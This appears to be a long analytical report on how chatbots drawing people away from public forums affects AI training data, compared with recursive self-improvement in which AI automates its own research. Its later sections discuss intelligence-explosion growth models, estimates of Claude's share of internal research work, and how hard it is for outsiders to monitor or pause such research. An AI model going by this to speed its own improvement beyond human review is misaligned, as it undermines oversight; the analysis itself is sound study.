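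The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn from verifiable rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, which suggests that much of the recent progress came from a method that needs little new public text. The timing fits only roughly, since Epoch AI dated the acceleration in an earlier analysis to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

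Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. In that paper, o1 had the best score on the full set, 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Comparing the two scores exaggerates the progress. Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The later test allowed tools. The questions have also been public since early 2025, so some of the answers may have entered training data. Still, these differences can hardly explain a rise of 66 percentage points.

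The prediction that later AI could be weaker than the AI of 2024 looks wrong so far. But it was about 2030, and the record up to 2026 does not rule out problems later. The models of 2026 could still learn from everything people posted before the decline, and the missing posts matter more as the older ones go out of date. An exam written in early 2025 cannot test whether a model understands a programming library released in 2026. Most benchmarks also need answers that a computer can mark, which favours the subjects where verifiable rewards work best.

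AI might also have improved even faster with more public text. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the shortage of good web text did hold back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. The essay does not measure how much progress was lost. Vincent and colleagues thought AI might permanently lack some abilities because nobody wrote the material they depend on, and no index can show abilities that never appear.

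### When the public stock runs out

Training sets have grown much faster than people write, so developers will eventually use up all the good public text. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates the useful stock at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that language models will exhaust high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies rush to buy up old books", 2026).

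The range is wide because the answer depends on how much text developers use now and how quickly that amount grows. Some of the K2 models trained on 22 trillion tokens. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay published by an American think tank, says that the training sets whose size is known come to a few hundred terabytes. At about four bytes per token, 300 terabytes would be 75 trillion tokens. The time left before a training set needs all 300 trillion tokens is then:

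| Size of training set now | If it grows by half each year | If it doubles each year | If it triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion tokens | 6.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 75 trillion tokens | 3.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

These dates run from 2027 to 2032, counted from 2026. Some training sets already include synthetic text, which postpones the dates, and developers can also train on the same text more than once.

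If developers used up the existing public text, they could improve models by adding more only as fast as people write it. Their models would not get worse, because the old text would still be available. IFP disputes the idea of "peak data" and argues that the main problem is access to existing data. In a report on AI in 2030 commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each of the possible limits it examined on computing power, electricity and data.

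The decline of forums hardly affects these dates. In 2018, people posted 4.5 million questions and answers on Stack Overflow. At 200 tokens each, that is 900 million tokens, or 0.0003% of 300 trillion. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of knowledge and skills it includes. Losing Stack Overflow barely changes the quantity of public text, but it could leave a serious gap in coverage if nobody describes new bugs elsewhere.

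### Verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards can take a model beyond what any person has written, because setting and checking a problem is often much easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, give a model the product to factor, and check the answer with one multiplication. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI-written web pages to affect pre-training but probably not post-training, which relies mostly on newly made data or on tasks like these.

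According to willdepue, developers are running short of tasks hard enough for this training, since the first large supply of graded mathematics and coding problems also came from the web. Companies have started building more tasks. Forethought describes how the start-up Mechanize turns existing software into tasks that require a model to build an equivalent program. This method still depends on human work, but it uses finished programs instead of forum posts.

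Forethought judges that skills learned this way still transfer to other work only to a limited extent, so a developer may have to build separate tasks for most parts of a job. Scores on professional work are consistent with this but are rising quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A weakness that large can therefore shrink within one model generation, even if public forums don't revive.

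### Deliberate synthetic data

Developers can make as much synthetic text as they want to pay for. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens would have cost $400 million. The real cost was probably far lower, because much smaller models can generate such text.

The harder limit is what the text can contain. Kang and colleagues cite the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4, who reported that synthetic textbooks especially helped with reasoning but could make a model less accurate on facts and more likely to hallucinate. In Kang and colleagues' own experiments, models did worse on words that were common in the test texts but rare or absent in training, and no single training set covered all of these words.

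Synthetic data can add new information if producing it involves an experiment. For example, a model can call every function in a new library, record what happens and turn the results into lessons. A reader commenting on willdepue's essay suggests doing something similar with simulated physical and biological systems, but warns that this does not work for something like the inside of a cell, which researchers do not yet understand well enough to simulate accurately.

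### Paid experts

AI companies already pay for human knowledge on a large scale. By willdepue's estimate, they spend about $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers and will spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year. One supplier, Mercor, reportedly has a few million experts under contract, compared with 10,000 contractors in Vincent and colleagues' hypothetical example.

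Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough idea of the price of a hard question with a checked answer. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and got 2,500 questions, or $200 per question, although the chance to be named as a co-author also attracted contributors. At that price, $7 billion would buy 35 million questions a year, 16 times as many as Stack Overflow received in its best year. Companies actually buy far fewer, because they increasingly pay for long demonstrations of specialised work. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models.

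Companies can pay for as much data as a public forum produces, but the data they buy is less likely to cover problems nobody foresaw. Programmers took such problems to Stack Overflow when they ran into them. A company that commissions data has to decide in advance what to ask for, and it may not know what its model is missing. The data also stays with whoever paid for it, so a university laboratory gains nothing from it.

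Experts also become less useful for training a model once it outperforms them, a limit Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling". Beyond it, developers have to create better examples from scratch, for instance by letting a model think about a problem for much longer than usual and training the next model on the result. Forethought expects this to slow progress, but acknowledges that the effect may be small, since the data in many fields is already close to the ceiling and progress may not have slowed there.

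### Conversations and agent sessions

Records of people using AI, such as coding agents' sessions, capture unforeseen problems. Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted by Slashdot, says that people have changed how they access knowledge and that the knowledge has not disappeared. But much of the knowledge about new problems is now in private logs.

Even the AI companies cannot see all of this data. Firms with rare and valuable knowledge have good reason to keep it from a supplier that might train a model on it and sell that model to their competitors. Another reader of willdepue's essay expects most large companies in this position to insist on zero data retention, under which the AI company stores nothing from their sessions. Anthropic already offers this to eligible customers, so AI companies may have no record of the sessions that would be most useful for training.

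The records are also ambiguous where nothing can be tested automatically. When someone asks about a leaking washing machine and then stops typing, the advice may have worked or they may have called a plumber. On a forum, they might have come back to say the seal was the problem, and others could have disagreed. The public summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic do not include a figure for how much such records contribute.

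### Scanned books

Old books are useful as training data because they were written before chatbots existed. TMTPost, drawing on court documents and an investigation by the news site 404 Media, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. The buyers do not care about subject and hardly care about price. Workers cut off the spines, feed the loose pages through fast scanners and send the remains for recycling.

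Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, and suppliers offered to scan between 500,000 and two million of them in six months. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that scanning books the company had bought and training on them was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026.

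If the average book has 75,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, two million books contain 200 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 22 trillion used for some of the K2 models. ISBNdb, a book database that arranges many of these purchases, lists 111 million titles. One copy of each would supply 11 trillion tokens, half of what those K2 models used, though many of the titles must be new editions of the same work.

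At $10 a book, a million tokens of printed text cost about $100, two and a half times the price of a million tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. Companies evidently think human writing is worth the extra money. Books can improve a model's knowledge of history or botany, but they add to the stock of training data only once, and books printed before 2022 contain no information about software released in 2027.

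### Mathematics and established software

The loss of new public discussion, even the closure of Stack Overflow, should do little to slow AI progress in mathematics and in programming with well-known tools. Both fields have large archives and ways to check answers automatically, and developers can generate new problems without waiting for people to post them. Models still learn from the new ideas of research mathematicians, but those ideas are published in papers, which do not depend on forum traffic.

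### New software and recent events

Models are likely to be out of date on new software, though tools can correct much of this. Forethought points out that today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that used it in different ways, rather than from the paper that introduced it. A new technique has no such collection, and a few AI-written articles would not replace one, because models need far more examples than people do.

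This matters less if the model can look things up. At Anthropic's prices, Claude Fable 5.2 can read a 150,000-token manual for a new library for $1.20, and rereading the stored copy costs 3 cents. It can then write a short program, run it, read the error message and try again. That should be enough for functions that the manual describes correctly and for faults that show up immediately.

It helps much less with a fault that appears only after three weeks of heavy use, or with the news that the library's only maintainer is about to quit. People used to learn such things from one another in public. Without a public record, every agent also has to solve the same problem again. If an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 to fix a hidden bug, the repair costs $6. If 10,000 programmers hit the same bug, they spend $60,000 in total on a fix that one forum post could have given them all.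 That waste would not stop anyone from using AI, and a company that trains on the sessions could teach its next model the answer.

News is harder to replace, because a model can't learn who won an election through testing. It has to find a report that somebody has written. With web search, the model can find that report when it answers a question, so it depends on public writing then rather than during training. This hardly matters for a national election, which hundreds of outlets cover. But if a town's last newspaper closes and its residents discuss the council's flood plans only in private groups, even a model with a perfect search engine won't find any reports about them.

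### Small languages

Speakers of small languages could end up with noticeably worse models than English speakers, because less text exists in their languages. Even Chinese has a shortage, according to TMTPost, which says that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than the entire supply of high-quality Chinese text. Chinese developers make up the difference with machine translation and synthetic data. A language with a few thousand speakers has far less text, and no automatic check can determine whether a sentence sounds natural to its speakers.

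A model can learn a lot from a small amount of the right material. In a 2024 test, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar, a dictionary and a few hundred translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same documents. But a linguist first had to spend time with the speakers and write the grammar. Translating sentences is also much easier than knowing what people in a place joke or argue about, which is the kind of knowledge found in public conversation.

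Scanning could help or harm these languages. TMTPost reports that the obscure books now disappearing from second-hand shops include works in minority and indigenous languages. A buyer may obtain text that no crawler could reach, but the text goes into a private archive, and scanning destroys the printed copy, which may be one of the last.

### Professional skill, local knowledge and taste

A shortage of data probably already slows AI progress in much professional work, but the decline of public forums is only a small part of the reason. According to willdepue, leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally complete data. That is a guess, since nobody has assembled such data. If it is right, the missing material consists mostly of procedures, case files and habits that were never public. For example, a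 hospital's way of deciding which patient to see first may be unwritten and known only to its nurses.

Some of this knowledge has reached the public through forum posts, such as a retired heating engineer's explanation of which boilers in a city's older flats tend to leak, and why. If such people stop posting, models' training data will include the official manual but not the exceptions to it. Companies can pay experts for skills that many customers want, such as reading a balance sheet. Few will pay for knowledge about one city's boilers, so local knowledge is more likely to stay out of AI systems permanently.

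Taste is difficult for a different reason. A verifier can confirm that an experiment ran correctly but not that it was worth running. Forethought notes that examples of code are plentiful while examples of good research judgement are scarce, and suggests that developers may have to record researchers' screens to collect them. For jokes, essays or furniture, companies can get a usable signal by asking paid raters or watching which answers users prefer. But one user's approving click does not show why people disagree, which a model could learn from a public argument between a reviewer and an angry reader. Without new arguments of that kind, a model could get better at producing what people liked some years ago.

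## How data loops differ from recursive self-improvement

Vincent and colleagues warned that AI could run short of human writing, and called this "the opposite of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. The effects are opposite, since a loss of data could hold AI back while this loop pushes it forward. But one affects the supply of training data and the other affects the work of building AI, and both can happen at the same time.

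### From Good's machine to a software-only loop

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated this as reinvestment, with a mind using its present ability to gain more.

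Good's argument leaves out how hard each step is. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even a better designer may slow down. More recent accounts try to address this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a "software-only singularity" in an interview. In this scenario, computing power stays fixed and the amount of non-synthetic data stays roughly fixed, but better AIs use these resources far more efficiently for AI research. The loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it dies out, and might produce ten years of progress in six months.

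Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a growth model of this loop. An important quantity in it is $r$, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and its capacity for research grows in step with the efficiency of its software. In this simplified version, each doubling takes

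$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. At $r = 2$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At $r = 1$ the pace is steady, and at $r = 0.5$ each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A loop can therefore reinforce itself and still slow down.

The formula can't hold forever, because if $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Davidson and Houlden's model therefore also includes a limit to how efficient software can get and diminishing returns from having many AIs work in parallel.

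Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. No AI can do this yet. But the loop can start earlier, because an AI that does only part of the research can still speed up the development of a better one.

### How far the two are opposites

In recursive self-improvement, better AI leads to even better AI. With displacement, worse chatbots would send some people back to the forums, so it isn't the exact opposite, a loop in which worse AI leads to even worse AI. A forum's decline can still reinforce itself, but through its members rather than the AI.

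Contamination is closer to the exact opposite of recursive self-improvement, since a worse model produces worse text for the next model to learn from. But a developer who notices the damage can leave out that text or go back to the old model, whereas nobody has a similar reason to discard an improvement.

The loops also differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to influence them:

| | Data loop | Recursive self-improvement |
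|---|---|---|
| Direction | Less or worse new public data, which could hold AI back | Better AI |
| What carries the effect | Public behaviour: where people ask, answer and publish | Research work: code, experiments and decisions about what to try |
| Who controls it | Nobody directly, although AI companies and website owners influence it | A few AI companies, and governments that regulate them |
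| Speed | Months for visits and questions, years for the loss of experts | Possibly months per step, limited by computing power and human review |
| Visibility | Anyone can count public posts, but private chats are hidden | Mostly hidden inside companies |
| How it could be stopped | Many people and websites would have to change what they do | The leading companies could stop the research or lose access to computing power |

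Research inside a company is much harder for outsiders to follow than a forum. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside these labs. Even though Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

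Slowing recursive self-improvement would require persuading fewer people than slowing a data loop, and it depends on a physical resource that others can check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research and could become a critical lever for slowing it. Stopping would still be difficult. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a meaningful pause would require several leading developers in several countries to stop and prove that they had. One company could stop immediately on its own, but another would take the lead.

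### Three cases that people confuse

Developers can train a model on a selection of its own outputs, such as proofs that a proof checker has accepted. People still choose the problems, set up the checker and design the training. This process is neither a data loop nor recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't change what the public writes and the model does none of the research. It would become part of recursive self-improvement if an AI took over the researchers' work and got better at it.

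A model that does AI research is part of recursive self-improvement if its results help produce a model that is better at research. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Better training code could contribute to a better Claude, which could then write even better training code. An AI that designs a better battery is also doing research, but the battery doesn't make the next AI better at designing batteries.

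An AI product is part of the data loop if it changes what the public writes, even if it does no AI research. For example, a cooking chatbot could draw so many people away from a recipe forum that nobody posts there anymore.

One coding agent can be an example of all three. Its developer trained it on attempts that passed automatic tests, the developer's researchers use it to build the next model, and programmers elsewhere ask it questions that they would once have posted on Stack Overflow. Evidence about one of the three is easily mistaken for evidence about another. An agent's high score on tasks with automatic tests doesn't show whether it can plan a research programme or whether programmers still write in public.

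### How far self-improvement has come

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development") explains the method. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise, while at the highest level nobody needs to be involved.

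None of the work reached the highest level, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. The exact figures could be off because Claude rated its own part in the work, but the rise in six months is still striking.

The 26% describes who does the work and doesn't show how much faster the research goes. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

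Anthropic's tests show a similar gap between carrying out research and directing it. On the training-code test, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. To test judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

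People who follow this evidence closely disagree about what comes next. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Patel's forecast changed largely because of results in mathematics, where AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can find out by trying it.

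Erdil is more doubtful. In the interview Patel published on 27 November, he gave the software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, put the chance above 50%. Erdil accepts that AI speeds up research, but thinks the evidence is too weak to give much confidence that the loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. METR's findings don't settle the disagreement, which is about what happens once people are no longer involved, because they concern a speed-up of about two times with people still doing much of the work.

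### Faster research with less data

A small formula shows how the two loops combine. It is an illustration, with no measurements behind it. Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to

$$R \cdot D^{\,b},$$

where $R$ is research productivity, $D$ is the amount of fresh data that developers can train on in each period, and $b$ measures how strongly progress depends on that data. If $R$ doubles and $D$ halves, the speed changes by a factor of

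$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^b = 2^{1-b}.$$

| $b$ | Speed if data halves | Speed if data halves and research productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Progress gets faster if $b$ is below 1 and slower if it is above 1. The threshold is 1 only because the two changes are the same size. If $R$ doubled while $D$ fell to a tenth, progress would slow if $b$ was above 0.3.

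Doubling $R$ takes more than doubling how fast researchers work, because they still have to wait for experiments and share limited computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Human review also limits the speedup. If AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets only about five times faster. Anthropic's staff already can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

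The value of $b$ is unknown, and measuring the speed of progress isn't enough to find it. Suppose progress at a company has doubled while its fresh data shrank by a fifth. If $b$ is zero, research productivity has doubled. If $b$ is 0.5, productivity must have risen by a factor of 2.2 to make up for the lost data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a faster rise in AI scores since 2024, which is ambiguous in the same way. The turn to reasoning models may have lowered $b$, but it may simply have been good research, which would count towards $R$.

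Anything that can replace new public writing lowers $b$, including verifiable rewards, paid experts and models that look things up. Suppose a developer gets as much useful data from such sources as from the public web. If the public half of the supply shrinks by 50%, the total shrinks by only 25%. Even if progress is proportional to the total, doubling $R$ then makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Without the other sources, its speed would have stayed the same. Models that learn from fewer examples would help too. Kokotajlo expects AI's inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated the research.

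The dependence grows when the archive goes out of date, when developers run short of checkable tasks, or when they turn to work they can't check automatically. It may also grow if research becomes easy and plentiful while new data stays scarce, because data could then become the bottleneck, much as code review has at Anthropic. The formula does not account for this growth because it treats $b$ as a constant. It also implies that, for any $b$ above zero, progress stops when $D$ reaches zero, although developers would still have the old archives and could still improve their methods. The formula is therefore only useful for moderate changes.

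A single $b$ for all of AI is also misleading. It is probably low in AI research and mathematics, because a computer can often check whether an idea worked, but it could be high for knowledge of a small town's affairs. An AI could then become better every few months at designing its successor while its knowledge of that town did not improve.

### How each loop could affect the other

Recursive self-improvement could make displacement worse, because the faster AI improves, the more kinds of questions move into private chats. The resulting loss of data would then slow AI progress, though only slightly if $b$ is low.

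AI researchers could also make the loss matter less by finding better ways to create and check synthetic data, or to train models on fewer examples. Better AI-written text would also make contamination less harmful, since the next model would learn fewer mistakes from it. None of this would bring the forum's members back, so people who still wanted the forum could go without it even if AI training no longer depended on it.

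A shortage of data could speed up self-improvement. Companies that can't get enough new text have more reason to invest in training with verifiable rewards, which teaches models skills that an AI researcher needs, such as writing and testing code. But the shortage could also slow self-improvement, for example if models knew too little about new software to use it in experiments.

The leading companies are the least exposed to this because they can learn from their own records. KSL reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and each can leave a record of what it tried. Suppose a company doubles its research productivity and replaces enough of the lost public data to keep 80% of its supply, while a university laboratory gains no productivity and loses half its data. With $b$ at 0.5, the company moves 1.8 times as fast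 as before and the laboratory 0.7 times as fast. If they started at the same pace, the company is now 2.5 times as fast as the laboratory. Together, the two loops could widen the gap between leading developers and everyone else, even if overall progress never slowed.

Stopping one loop would not stop the other. If every leading AI company paused its research, the chatbots already on sale would still answer questions that people used to ask on public forums. If people returned to those forums, AI agents could still run their experiments.

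## What can be reversed, and how

A feedback loop between AI and public writing could damage models, training data, communities of contributors, and knowledge that nobody has recorded. Some of this damage is quick to undo, but some is permanent.

| What is lost | Can anyone restore it? | Main cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's quality | Yes, if the developer kept the old model or clean data | Computing power | Hours to bring back an old model, months to train a new one |
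| Clean training data | Yes for text archived before late 2022, only partly for later text | Doing without recent material, or checking it | Little for old archives, much more for new text |
| A community | Sometimes | Staff, and persuading people to return together | Years |
| Unrecorded knowledge | Only while someone remembers it or can rediscover it | Interviews or new experiments | An hour in some cases, never in others |

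A degraded model is an expensive mistake, but there is a known way to fix it. The loss of unrecorded knowledge is the hardest to reverse. A programmer can work out the solution to a bug again if the bug still occurs, but what a heating engineer knew and never recorded can't be collected after the engineer has died.

Knowledge is more likely to survive when more people share it. Suppose that each person who can repair a certain old boiler has a 10% chance every year of dying, forgetting or becoming impossible to find. If only one person knows how, there is a 65% chance that the knowledge will be gone in ten years. If ten people know, the chance is 1.4%, though it rises to 27% after twenty years. Until the knowledge is gone, anyone who still has it could write it down in an afternoon.

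### Communities that tried to come back

LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, opened in 2009 and was busiest in 2011–13. Many core members then left for their own blogs, other projects or in-person meetings, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, and activity reached its low point in 2016–17. *LessWrong 2.0*, a plan for reviving the site, treated the decline as a coordination problem. Its author had asked prominent former writers about the decline, and those who replied said they were sorry the site had faded and were interested in returning together.

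The site relaunched in late 2017 with new software, a full-time team and a new book by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in instalments. EA Forum says activity has since recovered and stayed steady. *Data Analysis of LW*, by an analyst who worked for the site, reports a more mixed recovery. The number of people posting each month returned to about 75% of its earlier level, and voting and viewing also recovered, but commenting stayed far below its old level. About 5% of new users were still returning three months after joining, down from 20%, although the analyst had little confidence in either figure.

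The LessWrong relaunch resembles the temporary campaign in the community model, which lifts a small community past its threshold. But LessWrong kept its full-time team, so the relaunch may instead have worked by permanently improving conditions. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to remove the team and see whether people stayed.

Digg, a site where users voted on links to news stories, failed to come back. It launched in 2004 and once rivaled Reddit, but its owners sold it in 2012, according to Reuters' *A Year After Announcing Comeback, Digg Cuts Jobs*. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand in 2025 and opened a new version on 14 January 2026. TechSpot reports that the new version shut down exactly two months later.

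Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg's chief executive blamed an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts for making it impossible to trust the votes. The company also admitted that it had underestimated people's loyalty to their existing communities, writing that "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall" (quoted in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now*, 2026). Digg has since returned as an AI-powered news aggregator, according to Perez's *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed*. It is unclear whether the bots or the lack of returning users did more harm, but anyone who tried to revive an abandoned forum today would face both problems.

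Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 54,510 in March 2007, then fell to about 40,000 and stayed there for at least a year and a half, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. Research summarised in Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013) found that the share of newcomers who meant well had not changed since 2006, but that experienced editors and their software were undoing more of these newcomers' edits. A site can fix this kind of problem by changing its own rules.

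None of these three communities originally declined because of chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to Stack Overflow's chances of recovery. LessWrong's organisers could also contact the people they wanted back, which is much harder when millions of occasional users have left.

### Separating human writing from AI text

The simplest remedy for contamination is to use text that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crawl date is more reliable than the date on the page, which anyone can falsify.

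Old archives become less useful as they age. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) assume that data loses value at a constant rate $\delta$, so that a share $e^{-\delta t}$ of its value remains after $t$ years. Text from late 2022 would still have 82% of its value in late 2026 if $\delta$ were 5% a year, but only 30% if $\delta$ were 30% a year. The right rate depends on the subject. In their Data Leverage essay, Vincent and Pham separate "stable" data, such as English grammar, from data that goes out of date.

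For newer text, developers need some sign of where it came from. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera, an editing program or an AI service attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. OpenAI attaches these records to images its products generate. Anyone can check the signature, but screenshots and copied-and-pasted text don't carry the record, so a missing record is weak evidence of who made something.

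A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the wording. In one design, a secret rule marks half of all words as "green" at each point in a text, and the model chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. If 60% of its words are green, a 1,000-word text has 600 green words instead of the 500 expected in human writing, which would almost never happen by chance. A 200-word text would have 120 instead of 100, and about 0.3% of human texts of that length would have at least that many. Across a billion such human texts, that is about three million false alarms.

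Google watermarks text from its Gemini models, using a different method. But rewording a text weakens its watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. The studies of AI's share of the web all relied on detectors, which suggests that most AI text carries no readable watermark.

A different approach is to label the data that developers want. Vincent (2026), in *Attestation across the AI Supply Chain*, proposes "attestation objects", verifiable records of who contributed what, in what role, to which model or output, and who checked it. A medical publisher might sign a statement that a physician wrote a chapter on cardiology, and an outside auditor might confirm it. Other records would show which doctors reviewed the finished model's answers.

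The checking is expensive. Vincent imagines 30 medical specialties with 1,000 test cases each, and ten doctors each spending half an hour on every case. That comes to 150,000 hours, or $30 million at $200 an hour, to review one version of one model. Buyers may not care enough to cover such costs. Companies could also recruit an impressive number of doctors without improving their models, and a few certifiers could become very powerful. A physician's signature doesn't prove that they wrote the chapter without a chatbot, so its value depends largely on whether professional bodies punish false claims.

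Vincent hopes that insurers, regulators and large customers will demand attestations, starting in areas such as health. AI companies' descriptions of their training data are still short and vague, and each company would rather let others adopt any common standard first.

### Links back and shared conversations

Labels can keep AI text out of a dataset, but they do not bring back people who have stopped writing. The proposals drawn from two of the mathematical models are to limit the AI's accuracy or to screen what enters an archive. Most other proposals are meant to give people a reason to contribute.

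The mildest remedy is to credit sources and link to them. The first chatbots gave no links, while newer ones that search the web often do. In the same Data Leverage essay, Vincent and Pham point out that AI can hurt a site by using its content without credit and by competing for people's attention. Links address only the first problem. Google's AI Overviews, for example, include links and still reduce clicks to outside sites.

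Better records of use could still help sites argue for payment. NISO (2026), an American standards organisation for publishers and libraries, describes a workshop in Cambridge where about two dozen experts from publishing, libraries and AI companies discussed provenance, citation and the reporting of use. They had not yet decided which projects to attempt.

People can also publish their conversations with AI. In *An open commons for code agent traces*, Trace Commons invites programmers to donate logs of their coding agent sessions to a public dataset. Its software removes file paths, usernames and passwords on the donor's own computer, and the donor reviews the rest before sending it. This makes public some data that would otherwise stay with one company.

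Cleaning the logs thoroughly is hard because an agent may have read private files and copied parts of them into the log. Mistakes can also be permanent. *Transcript Donation Lab*, a similar tool, warns users that other people may copy a donated log, so removing it later may not withdraw it completely. Publishing a log replaces some of the lost knowledge, but it also adds AI text to the public supply, since AI wrote much of the log. The log's test results make it more useful than an unchecked blog post, and a developer at least knows where it came from.

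Donating a log takes effort, just as answering a forum question does, but the donor gets no thanks or votes. Vincent and Pham therefore also suggest rules that require AI companies to make such data open or let users take it elsewhere.

### Paying creators

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that AI companies pay creators nothing outside a limited number of licensing deals. A blogger cannot negotiate with every AI company. The paper mentions the Brave browser as a possible model because it gives registered sites a small amount of cryptocurrency when people visit them. Even when a company pays, the money may not reach the contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation sought licensing deals to offset the server costs caused by scraping, according to *Mining the commons*, but Wikimedia's editors remain volunteers.

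Whether it is fair to pay authors according to how much their work influences a model's answers depends on who controls the model. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) showed in experiments on a small model that a company's training choices can shift measured influence towards copyright-free books while the model keeps imitating the authors the company should be paying. Such a scheme could therefore give companies a financial incentive to train models in ways that reduce payments to authors.

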